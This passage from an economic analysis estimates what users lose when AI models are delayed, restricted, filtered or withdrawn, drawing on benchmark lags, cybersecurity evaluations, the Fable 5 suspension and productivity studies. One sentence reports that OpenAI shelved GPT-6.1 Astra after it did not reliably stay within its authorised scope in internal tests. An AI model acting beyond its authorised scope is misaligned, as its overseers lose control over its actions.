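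Users seem to differ in what they would do. In a survey of 69 paying ChatGPT users for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), about 44% said they would keep their plan after a 25% price rise, 22% would move to a cheaper plan, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools altogether. The sample is small, and a price rise is milder than losing access. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes a similar split. Businesses with critical tasks pay high prices for the models they want, while hobbyists tend to choose cheaper ones. Those high prices are a good reason to estimate the businesses' losses separately, although they do not prove that the businesses have no alternative.

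### Delay, restricted access and filtering

A delay affects every user, but only for a limited time. The sum covers all uses during the delay and during the few weeks after release when people take up the model. It must also include any later months when users receive benefits that were only deferred. In those months V minus A is negative, because users are getting something they would already have had without the safeguard.

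If the developer restricts access to vetted users, those users keep the model and lose only the time they spend applying. Everyone else loses V minus A for as long as the restriction lasts. The loss depends heavily on whom the developer admits. If it admits the specialists from the example above, the people it excludes can replace most of what they lose. But a vetting process that favours large companies might exclude small ones with an equally strong need.

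A filter blocks individual requests and users keep the model for everything else, so V includes only the harmless requests that the filter wrongly blocks. Asking another model a single question takes little effort, especially for people who already use several. Fradkin found that four popular apps each used a mix of models. But competitors may block the same requests, so the few benefits users lose may be hard to replace. A filter may also stay in place for years.

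The following hypothetical figures are for a model worth £10 million a month and exclude discounting and switching costs. Vetted users account for 60% of its value, and the filter wrongly blocks requests worth 1%.

| Safeguard | Value withheld per month | Duration | Replaceability | Forgone benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | £10 million | 3 months | 0.72 | £8.4 million |
| Vetted access | £4 million | 12 months | 0.8 | £9.6 million |
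| Filter | £0.1 million | 24 months | 0.5 | £1.2 million |

A year of vetted access costs users more than the delay, even though most of the model's value remains available and the excluded users have better substitutes. The filter costs them least, but if it wrongly blocked requests worth 10% of the model's value, users would lose £12 million, more than under either other safeguard.

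## Finding substitutes and dating their arrival

The examples so far used invented figures for replaceability. To estimate a real figure, an analyst must identify which other products can do what the withheld model does and when each became available. Published data on average catch-up times for competitors are a starting point, but these times vary widely between tasks.

### From a capability to a list of tasks

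Developers tend to describe what a model can do in broad terms, such as "cybersecurity" or "scientific research". Another model may match part of such a category and fail at the rest, so the analyst should list the jobs that users would give the model, with the standard each result has to meet. For a cybersecurity model, the list might include:

- finding weaknesses in a program's source code
- writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known weakness and so proves that it is real
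- deciding which weaknesses to fix first
- attacking a test network, from first access to full control
- writing rules that detect intruders

For each task, the analyst searches older models, competitors' models, open-weight models and narrow tools for the earliest one that meets the standard. If it was already available when the withheld model was due, the lag is zero. If nothing meets the standard yet, the analyst has to forecast a range of dates when something will. The analyst should also record each substitute's access terms and price.

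A substitute arrives when users can start working with it, which may be long after a company announces it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists both dates in its table of models. For OpenAI's o3, it gives 20 December 2024 as the publication date and 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version customers could use. An analyst who used the first date would count o3 as a substitute almost four months too early.

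Access terms determine who can switch. Epoch's table separates models that customers can use through an API (a connection that lets their own software send requests) from models available only through the company's website or app. It also separates open-weight models that anyone may use for any purpose from those whose licence restricts use. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to another company could run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it could not use an API. The same task may therefore need a separate entry for each group of users.

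The cost of a finished task is more informative than the price per token. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, compares the costs of pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. In another pair, the older Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures leave out tasks that either model sometimes failed, where a user would also pay for repeated attempts and for someone to notice the failures.

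### How often the lead changes

An analyst with no data on a particular task can use the general pace of competition to estimate roughly how soon a substitute might arrive. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI used it to identify every model since March 2023 that scored higher than all earlier ones, and counted the days between successive releases of these models.

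OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, becoming the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest of them, at 98 days. At that pace, a better model would probably appear before a three-month delay ended.

A substitute might come from the same company. OpenAI's o1 took the lead from its o1-mini. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led one after another from 10 June, and no competitor overtook them on Epoch's scores until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. A safeguard that delays one model may also delay its successor, so an analyst should check the successor's schedule before counting it as a substitute.

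A more direct method is to look up the withheld model's score and find the first model from another company that reached it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March 2026 and scores 157.9. Claude Opus 4.8 came out 84 days later and scores 158.3. Claude Opus 4.7 came out only 42 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, but it scores 156.3. Epoch's confidence intervals run from 155.4 to 165.5 for GPT-5.4 Pro and from 153.5 to 163.9 for Opus 4.7, so the scores don't reliably show which of the two is better. Counting Opus 4.7 as a match would halve the estimated lag.

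Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. The index also has the limits of the benchmarks it combines. The median lead of seven weeks is a poor guide for a model that is far ahead of everything on sale. GPT-4's lead of 352 days may be a better precedent, although there were fewer strong competitors then.

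### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the most dependable substitutes in one respect because, as AISI points out, providers can't change or withdraw them once people have downloaded them. But they are usually less capable than the leading closed models.

To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of these recalculations.

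The average lag was four months under a rule that is generous to open-weight models, and six months when Epoch required a higher estimated score. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and because leading companies do not always release their best models. The second reason matters most here, since the index may not cover withheld models.

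The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other. A four-month lag for open-weight models can therefore equal about eight and a half months of one company's progress.

Some users would have to wait longer for a substitute. According to Epoch's review of 2025, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so organisations that bar Chinese models have fewer choices. The American open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 140.6 on Epoch's index, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scores 152.7. Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

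#### The lag in cybersecurity

AISI measured the lag for one field in two ways. The first used 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill, such as working out how a program operates without seeing its source code. AISI gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

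The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cybersecurity even when new.

AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because AISI has few such simulations. It also warns against applying these results to other capabilities, or assuming that open-weight models will match more recent advances as quickly. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart later tested the open-weight Kimi K3, the model beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits for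 the Chrome browser.

#### What a lag costs

The same lag costs users more when models are improving faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, offers a way to estimate how much. AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, where length means the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If a substitute is L months behind and the length doubles every D months, then:

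relative task length = 2^(−L/D)

A substitute four months behind the leader could therefore handle tasks about 55% as long, and one seven months behind could handle tasks about 36% as long. With AISI's earlier estimate of an eight-month doubling time, the figures would be 71% and 55%.

These percentages are not estimates of q, the share of the value that switchers keep, because users' jobs differ in length. The doubling time is also uncertain, since AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and limited how many tokens each model could use. The two newest models it tested, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than the trend predicted.

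### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software, so everyone else had to use something different.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, reports that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones. It finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and was already available to ordinary customers. But for a security team that needs to know whether an attacker could take over its whole network, a model that gets through half the attack may be much less than half as useful as one that completes it.

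OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available through its API on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. In AISI's May results, GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Judging by this result alone, the restriction delayed other users' access to the capability by about two weeks.

That estimate is too optimistic because it rests on a weaker version of Mythos Preview. AISI had since received a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No other model had completed Cooling Tower. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Glasswing participants had the stronger version, while some of the first comparisons used an early one. The tie at 3 out of 10 was therefore between GPT-5.5 and a less capable model than the one Anthropic was withholding.

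Ten attempts are also very few. A model that succeeds 3 times out of 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. If two equally good models made 10 attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, the successes would be split 6 to 3 or more unevenly over a third of the time. The Last Ones alone cannot establish that GPT-5.5 equalled the early version or that the later version was better than GPT-5.5.

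Epoch's wider comparison combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. The version available to Glasswing participants was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Harder tests showed the difference between the two models, but people had overlooked it partly because both scored close to the maximum on many of the older benchmarks.

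Mythos Preview's advantage in finding weaknesses was much less certain. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and Epoch notes that older models might have found the same weaknesses with the same spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. Even so, Epoch considers the model better at judging how serious a weakness is and generally less prone to false alarms, which saves time for the people who check its findings.

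Splitting the capability into tasks gives a different answer for each:

| Task | Substitute for users without access | Available | Closeness to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | Older models | Before April 2026 | Possibly close, with more false alarms |
| Completing The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 3 of 10 against 6 of 10 |
| Completing Cooling Tower | None in AISI's May results | – | 0 against 3 of 10 |
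| Writing exploits | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Well behind |

An analyst would also have to check what ordinary customers could do with GPT-5.5. A government institute's test measures what a model can do, but the company may refuse some of the same requests from the public. Mythos Preview also remained restricted after this first substitute arrived. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported on 15 May that Anthropic still considered the model too powerful for general release.

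### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

In the Mythos case, other users had to rely partly on a competitor, but when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it offered its own substitute, GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI called Sol close to GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October but dropped the plan after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

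This claim compares Sol with the previous model, but the users' loss depends on how Sol compares with the withheld one. If GPT-6.1 Astra was only slightly better than GPT-6 Astra, a model close to GPT-6 Astra replaces nearly everything users lost. If GPT-6.1 Astra was much better at some task, Sol might replace very little of that improvement. OpenAI can best judge this because it can run the same tests on all three models. "Close" is also a seller's description, and it could refer to an average that hides weak results on particular tasks.

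Sol's lower cost matters because some customers would have preferred Sol even with GPT-6.1 Astra on sale. Suppose a job is worth £100 to a customer if Astra does it and £88 if Sol does it. If Astra's price is £20 and Sol's is £4, the customer gains £80 from using Astra and £84 from using Sol, and so loses nothing when OpenAI shelves Astra.

A customer with a harder job might value it at £300 with Astra and £240 with Sol. At the same prices, the customer would gain £280 from Astra and £236 from Sol, so the shelving costs this customer £44. The loss to society is £60 minus any savings in computing costs from using Sol, which is also £44 if the £16 price difference entirely reflects computing costs. An analyst who only counted the customers who moved to Sol could not tell which of them had lost anything.

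Sol's low price should not count as a benefit of shelving Astra unless OpenAI released Sol, or cut its price, because of that decision.

### AlphaFold 3 and its reproductions

AlphaFold 3 is an older and more complete case, in which independent groups rebuilt a narrow tool that its developers had withheld. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described the method in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code. Researchers could use a free website for non-commercial work, but it limited daily use and restricted the choice of molecules, so most could not test their own candidate drugs.

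Other groups then built their own versions from the published description:

| Tool | Available from | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 website | May 2024 | Anyone, for limited non-commercial work |
| HelixFold3 (Baidu) | August 2024 | Non-commercial users, with the code |
| Chai-1 (Chai Discovery) | September 2024 | Anyone through a website, including drug companies |
| AlphaFold 3 code | November 2024 | Non-commercial users, with academics able to request the trained parameters |
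| Boltz-1 (researchers at MIT) | November 2024 | Anyone, for any purpose, with the code and trained parameters |

The lag therefore depended on the user. A university biologist who needed a few ordinary protein structures could use the website from the first day. A drug company could not use AlphaFold 3 commercially and waited four months for Chai-1. A company that wanted to modify a model and run it on confidential data without licence restrictions waited six months for Boltz-1. Google DeepMind released its own code in November, but this helped the two companies little because the licence still excluded commercial use.

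The reproductions performed similarly to the original on the benchmarks their makers chose. Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 placed small molecules correctly in 77% of cases on a standard test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The Boltz-1 team claimed accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. Similar averages do not guarantee similar results for every kind of molecule, and a drug company cares most about the molecules it is working on.

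Later reproductions did more than copy AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2, released in June 2025 under an equally permissive licence, also estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 was not built to do. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, which co-developed AlphaFold 3, described a new system that it said was considerably more accurate, and kept it for its own drug research. The 2024 reproductions could replace AlphaFold 3 but not its successor.

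A substitute may take longer to arrive than these lags if the original model's developer publishes nothing, because the other groups had a detailed paper to work from. It may arrive sooner for tasks on which several companies are already competing.

### Why equal scores do not prove equal usefulness

The cybersecurity and protein examples involve specialised work, but for more ordinary office tasks, a new model may add very little. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from 238 business school cases. One question is to value a carmaker, and another is to advise a hospital on whether to promote a difficult but excellent doctor. The model being tested reads the case and writes an answer, which a second AI model marks against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution.

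Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 88.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from February, scored 88.4%, so on these questions business customers had a model that did just as well nearly four months earlier. An analyst who used Epoch's general index would instead expect them to lose a lot without Fable 5, because Fable 5 is 7.6 points ahead of Sonnet 4.6 on that index, almost as much as the average gap between the best models and the best open-weight ones.

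The result is still only about scores, and their meaning depends on how answers are marked. The 88% figures include credit for partly correct answers. Under a stricter rule that counts an answer only if it satisfies every item on the checklist, Fable 5 scored 50.9% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.6%, still too close to separate them.

The scoring rule makes a large difference for Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It scored 81.6% with partial credit, or 92% of Sonnet 4.6's score, but 32.0% under the strict rule, or 65% of Sonnet 4.6's. A consultant who wants a first draft to revise might lose little by switching to Gemini, but one who needs a complete answer every time could lose a lot.

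Models with the same average score may also succeed on different questions. Patel and colleagues took the best score on each question from Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The average rose to 92.8%, more than four points above the best single model, so each model handled some questions better than the others. A customer whose work resembles the questions the substitute handles worse will lose more than the difference in average scores. Average scores also ranged from 80% in marketing and sales to 95% in business and government relations.

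The marks omit some things that matter to users. The checklist does not penalise false or unsupported statements that an answer adds to the required points. A model that made twice as many of these as another could still get the same score, but its users would spend much longer checking its answers. Each model also answers only once, whereas a real client would ask follow-up questions and supply more information.

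Patel and colleagues suggest that Fable 5 may perform similarly to Sonnet 4.6 on business cases because Anthropic focused the newer model on software engineering. If so, programmers would lose most from a delay, and BusinessCaseBench would not measure their loss. An analyst should therefore look for a test that resembles the users' work and is hard enough to distinguish the models. If none exists, the developer could give the withheld model and the best substitute the same sample of real jobs. Users who don't know which model produced which result could then judge how much of each they could use.

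## Measuring what users lost when a model was withdrawn

Test scores show what a substitute can do, but not how much less people get done when they have to use it. In June 2026, users of Claude Fable 5 lost access to it for 19 days, while other models remained available. A study of their programming found no clear drop in the work they finished. But it could not measure how long the work took, and experiments on other jobs suggest that newer models save time.

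### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The order did not affect Anthropic's older models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

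Press accounts disagree about how long the withdrawal lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds it down to two weeks, while *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives three weeks. An analyst who multiplies a weekly loss by the length of a withdrawal should calculate that length from the dates it began and ended.

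The suspension resembled a delayed launch in some ways. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few users could have built their work around it. Users could also still use Anthropic's older models and competitors' products. However, the suspension came without warning, and it was not quite a case of one developer holding back alone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also had a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July. Without that preview, users might have had a better substitute sooner.

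### Separating the model from its users

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension of Fable 5 as a natural experiment to estimate what access to the model was worth to programmers. Because the suspension came at a moment users did not choose, the same people's work could be compared with and without the model. Comparing people who adopt the newest model with everyone else would mix the model's effect with other differences, since adopters may be more skilled or may save the model for their hardest jobs.

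The data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A programmer proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, which someone with permission can accept and merge into the project. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line that names the model it used. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who worked with Fable 5 in its first three days, and 8,908 others who used Claude Opus 4.8 but had no pull requests naming Fable 5.

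The outcome is the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua compared the two groups by a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of access = (Fable users' merge rate with Fable 5 − their merge rate without it) − (other developers' change over the same days)

If the Fable users' rate were 3 percentage points higher when they had the model, but other developers' rate were also 1 point higher on those days, the estimated effect would be 2 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a public holiday. Hua's version also adjusts for lasting differences between individual developers. For the periods with Fable 5, it averages the three days before the suspension and the two weeks after the model returned.

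The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the suspension. Hua tested this by comparing the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5 came out. Nobody had the model in either period, so the estimated effect should be zero. It was −2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate shows that differences of two or three points can appear in these data when no one has gained or lost Fable 5.

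### What changed during the suspension

During the suspension, 74.6% of the Fable users' Claude-labeled pull requests were labeled Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (−1.4 to +4.3). Losing the model meant about one fewer merge per 100 pull requests, with a plausible range from four fewer to one more. When Hua allowed 28 days for merging instead of seven, the difference was 0.6 points (−2.1 to +3.3). Some of this small loss may therefore have been a delay, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that.

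These figures describe the effect of having access to Fable 5, which developers did not use for everything. It accounted for 82.3% of their labelled pull requests before the suspension and 26.9% after it. Hua therefore divided the estimate by the difference in use, about 54 percentage points, to get the effect on a pull request that used the model. The result is 2.7 points, with a wide interval from −2.6 to +8.0. This larger figure is the better starting point for estimating the loss per use, and the smaller one is the better measure of the loss per user.

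Much of the gap in merge rates between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came from who used each model and in which projects, so comparing the overall rates would have been misleading. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of pull requests naming Opus 4.8, the older model, and 89.2% of those naming Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

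Hua also studied developers who switched to a newer Claude model when it came out, comparing each developer's merge rate in the week before the release with the rate in the week after. This is weaker evidence of causation because the developers chose to switch, but it covers more people, with 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests.

| Upgrade in 2026 | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro | Developers | Change in merge rate (95% interval) |
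|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 points | 115 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 points | 113 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 points | 404 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 points | 458 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 points | 118 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

Together, the upgrades changed the merge rate by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Developers who did not switch also merged slightly less after the releases, and a fault in Claude Code affected both Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the week after 4.7 came out, so we can't conclude that newer models made the work worse. But if they had greatly increased the share of work that developers could finish, there should have been some sign of it in these results.

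### What the merge rate misses

The merge rate had little room to rise, because the future users of Fable 5 already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week before it came out. Even a perfect model could have added only about seven points. Hua also checked the share merged within one hour, which had more room to rise because it started at about 75%. Access to Fable 5 did not change that share either, but the interval runs from −5.8 to +5.8 points.

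The merge rate is also a weak measure of code quality in this sample. Hua examined 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study and found that 95% were merged by the same developer who opened them. For 90%, no other account had approved the change. The typical pull request waited less than half an hour. A developer who merges their own code has decided that it is good enough to keep, but a colleague might have found faults in it or asked for a simpler version. If Fable 5 wrote better code than Opus 4.8 but developers accepted both, the merge rate would not reflect the difference.

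Hua also looked for faults using reversed changes and automated checks. Developers reversed only 0.3% of merged changes within 30 days, too few to compare the models. After the five upgrades, the share of pull requests that failed at least one automated check rose by 0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). Test and build failures were 6.4 points higher during the Fable 5 periods than during the suspension, but Hua had no control group for that comparison and gives it little weight. None of this suggests that users lost much quality by going back to Opus 4.8, although automated checks find only the kinds of fault they were written to find.

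The biggest omission is time. If Fable 5 finished a job in 20 minutes and Opus 4.8 took an hour with several corrections, each would count as one merged pull request. Developers might have used the time saved to open more pull requests, but the number they opened did not visibly drop during the suspension. Fable users opened an average of 4.8 a day before the model's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua does not treat this as an estimate of the effect, because the control group's numbers fell throughout the period for reasons connected with how Hua had selected the group. After upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%, which is compatible with no benefit or with a fairly valuable one.

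The sample also excludes private code, where most commercial programming takes place. Even in public projects, only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in the description, as Hua's method requires. Pull requests with any Claude label made up about 7% of the Fable users' output during the suspension. The rest might have come from a different tool or from the developers themselves.

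Hua's main estimate gives every pull request equal weight, so people who open hundreds of them count most. When Hua gave every developer equal weight, the effect of Fable 5 rose to 3.7 points, with an interval of −5.5 to +12.9. A version that included all the developers' pull requests, labelled or not, gave 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). This was the only statistically significant gain among the many variations, so it could easily be chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that the typical user lost as little as the heaviest users.

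Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI models jobs that older models can already do. In an Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, more than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. If Hua's explanation is right, longer withdrawals could cause greater losses. People need time to discover which harder jobs a new model can take on, and Hua observed developers for only a week after each upgrade. A six-month delay might deprive them of uses they would not have found in the first 19 days.

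### Experiments that measured time

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured what Hua could not. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their professions, such as revising a report on a company's expansion or evaluating contracts with suppliers. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 AI models or no AI. Experts graded the results, and participants earned double pay for good work.

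Each year of progress in the models reduced the time people took per task by about 8%. The reduction was 10.7% a year for tasks that mainly involved analysis and writing. For tasks that required several steps with other software, it was 4.8% and not statistically significant. Merali warns that the experiment may understate what current models can do on these multi-step tasks, because the participants used a chatbot with little access to other tools.

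Merali's figures give a rough estimate of q, the fraction of a model's value that a substitute provides. Averaged over all 13 models, people with AI earned 81.3% more basic pay per minute than people without it, mostly because they worked faster. If the better model makes a worker 1.813 times as productive as working alone, then one a year older, which needs 8% more progress to catch up, makes the worker about 1.668 times as productive:

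q = (1.813 × 0.92 − 1) ÷ (1.813 − 1) = 0.82

The older model therefore provides about 82% of the gain from AI. For a substitute four months behind, the same calculation gives 94%. Both percentages apply an average from 2022–2025 models to the better of two models, and they cover tasks that took about 26 minutes. They also assume that progress is smooth, but Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 and scored almost 11 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro.

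Although Merali found a benefit from newer models and Hua did not, their results are compatible. In each of Hua's five upgrades, the new model came out between six weeks and three months after the old one. At Merali's rate, three months of progress would reduce task time by about 2%, far too little for Hua to detect in the number of pull requests. Programming with Claude Code also involves many steps with other software, and Merali found no clear improvement on that kind of task.

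The two studies' results are more similar for finished work. In Merali's experiment, reports that people wrote with an AI model averaged about 4.3 out of 7, whether the model was weak or strong. The best models scored more than 6 when they did the analysis and writing tasks without human help. People improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. A company whose staff rewrite everything may therefore lose little quality if it has to use an older model, while one that uses the output directly could lose much more.

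That pattern may not apply to every profession. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, in which better models improved both speed and quality. A tenfold increase in training compute made translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. If the withdrawn model was used for translation, an average over all translators would understate what the less skilled ones lost.

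### Evidence from an upgrade to GitHub Copilot

*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) studied an older programming tool and also found that a better model led to more work. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, launched in October 2021 supporting the programming language Python but not R. The study compared 1,187 Python packages (collections of reusable code) with the same number of similar R packages.

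After the launch, contributions to the Python packages rose by 28% to 40% relative to the R packages, depending on the statistical method. Yeverechyahu and colleagues found a further increase after GitHub improved Copilot's underlying model in June 2022, and this increase was greater for maintenance and small improvements than for new features. If programmers had then lost the improved model but kept the original Copilot, the projects might have received fewer contributions.

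This is evidence that an older model does not always fully replace a newer one, but it does not show how much of the increase came from the upgrade. More programmers may have started using Copilot during the same months, which would have raised contributions even if the model had stayed the same. The study also tracks projects, so it does not show whether existing contributors did more or new ones joined. Coding models in 2022 had much more room for improvement than the ones Hua studied.

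Copilot's launch and Merali's experiment suggest that having any AI model matters much more than having a newer one. People in Merali's experiment earned 81.3% more per minute with AI than without it, but a year of AI progress reduced their task time by only 8%. If the pattern holds for other work, most of a new model's value is replaceable while an older one remains on sale.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

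Users should lose more when a whole service is withdrawn than when only its latest version is. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month, which allowed a test of this. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) follows more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, comparing the four working days before the ban with the four after it began.

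The ban had no significant effect on overall output. On an average day, about 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub, and the estimated change in Italy was an increase of 0.6 percentage points. But Italian users became less likely to close issues (reports of faults or requests for changes), a loss that total output doesn't show. The share who closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 points from an average of 1.4%, or roughly a third.

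Less experienced users, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky identified by their newer GitHub accounts, did more work without ChatGPT. On the first two working days of the ban, they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving them wrong answers and they hadn't noticed the errors. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. In the earlier formula, A was greater than V for these users over those few days, so they gained from the withdrawal.

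This result is a poor guide to the effect of a ban today, because the ChatGPT of early 2023 made many more programming errors than current models. The ban was also incomplete. GitHub Copilot remained available, and searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy after the announcement. Italian programmers coped for four days partly by using other AI tools and perhaps partly by continuing to use ChatGPT, so the small overall effect does not measure what they would have lost without any AI.

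Italian developers protested online that the ban had taken away an essential part of their daily routine, but their output on GitHub hardly changed. The ban may still have inconvenienced them in ways that GitHub data do not record.

### Diversion ratios

To find out which substitutes people used, an analyst needs the diversion ratio for each alternative, which is the share of the withdrawn model's users who move to it. Estimates of average output do not provide this information.

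Suppose a developer withdraws a model with 1,000 equally valuable users. If 600 move to its older model, 250 go to a rival and 150 stop using AI for the job, the ratios are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The analyst then multiplies each ratio by the fraction of the original value that the alternative provides, which is zero for the users who stop. If the older model provides 90% and the rival 85%, replaceability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.85, or about 0.75, before subtracting switching costs.

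#### Where the Fable users went

Hua's figure of 74.6% for Opus 4.8 counts only pull requests with a Claude label, so it is not a diversion ratio. Pull requests from users who moved to a competitor's programming tool would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

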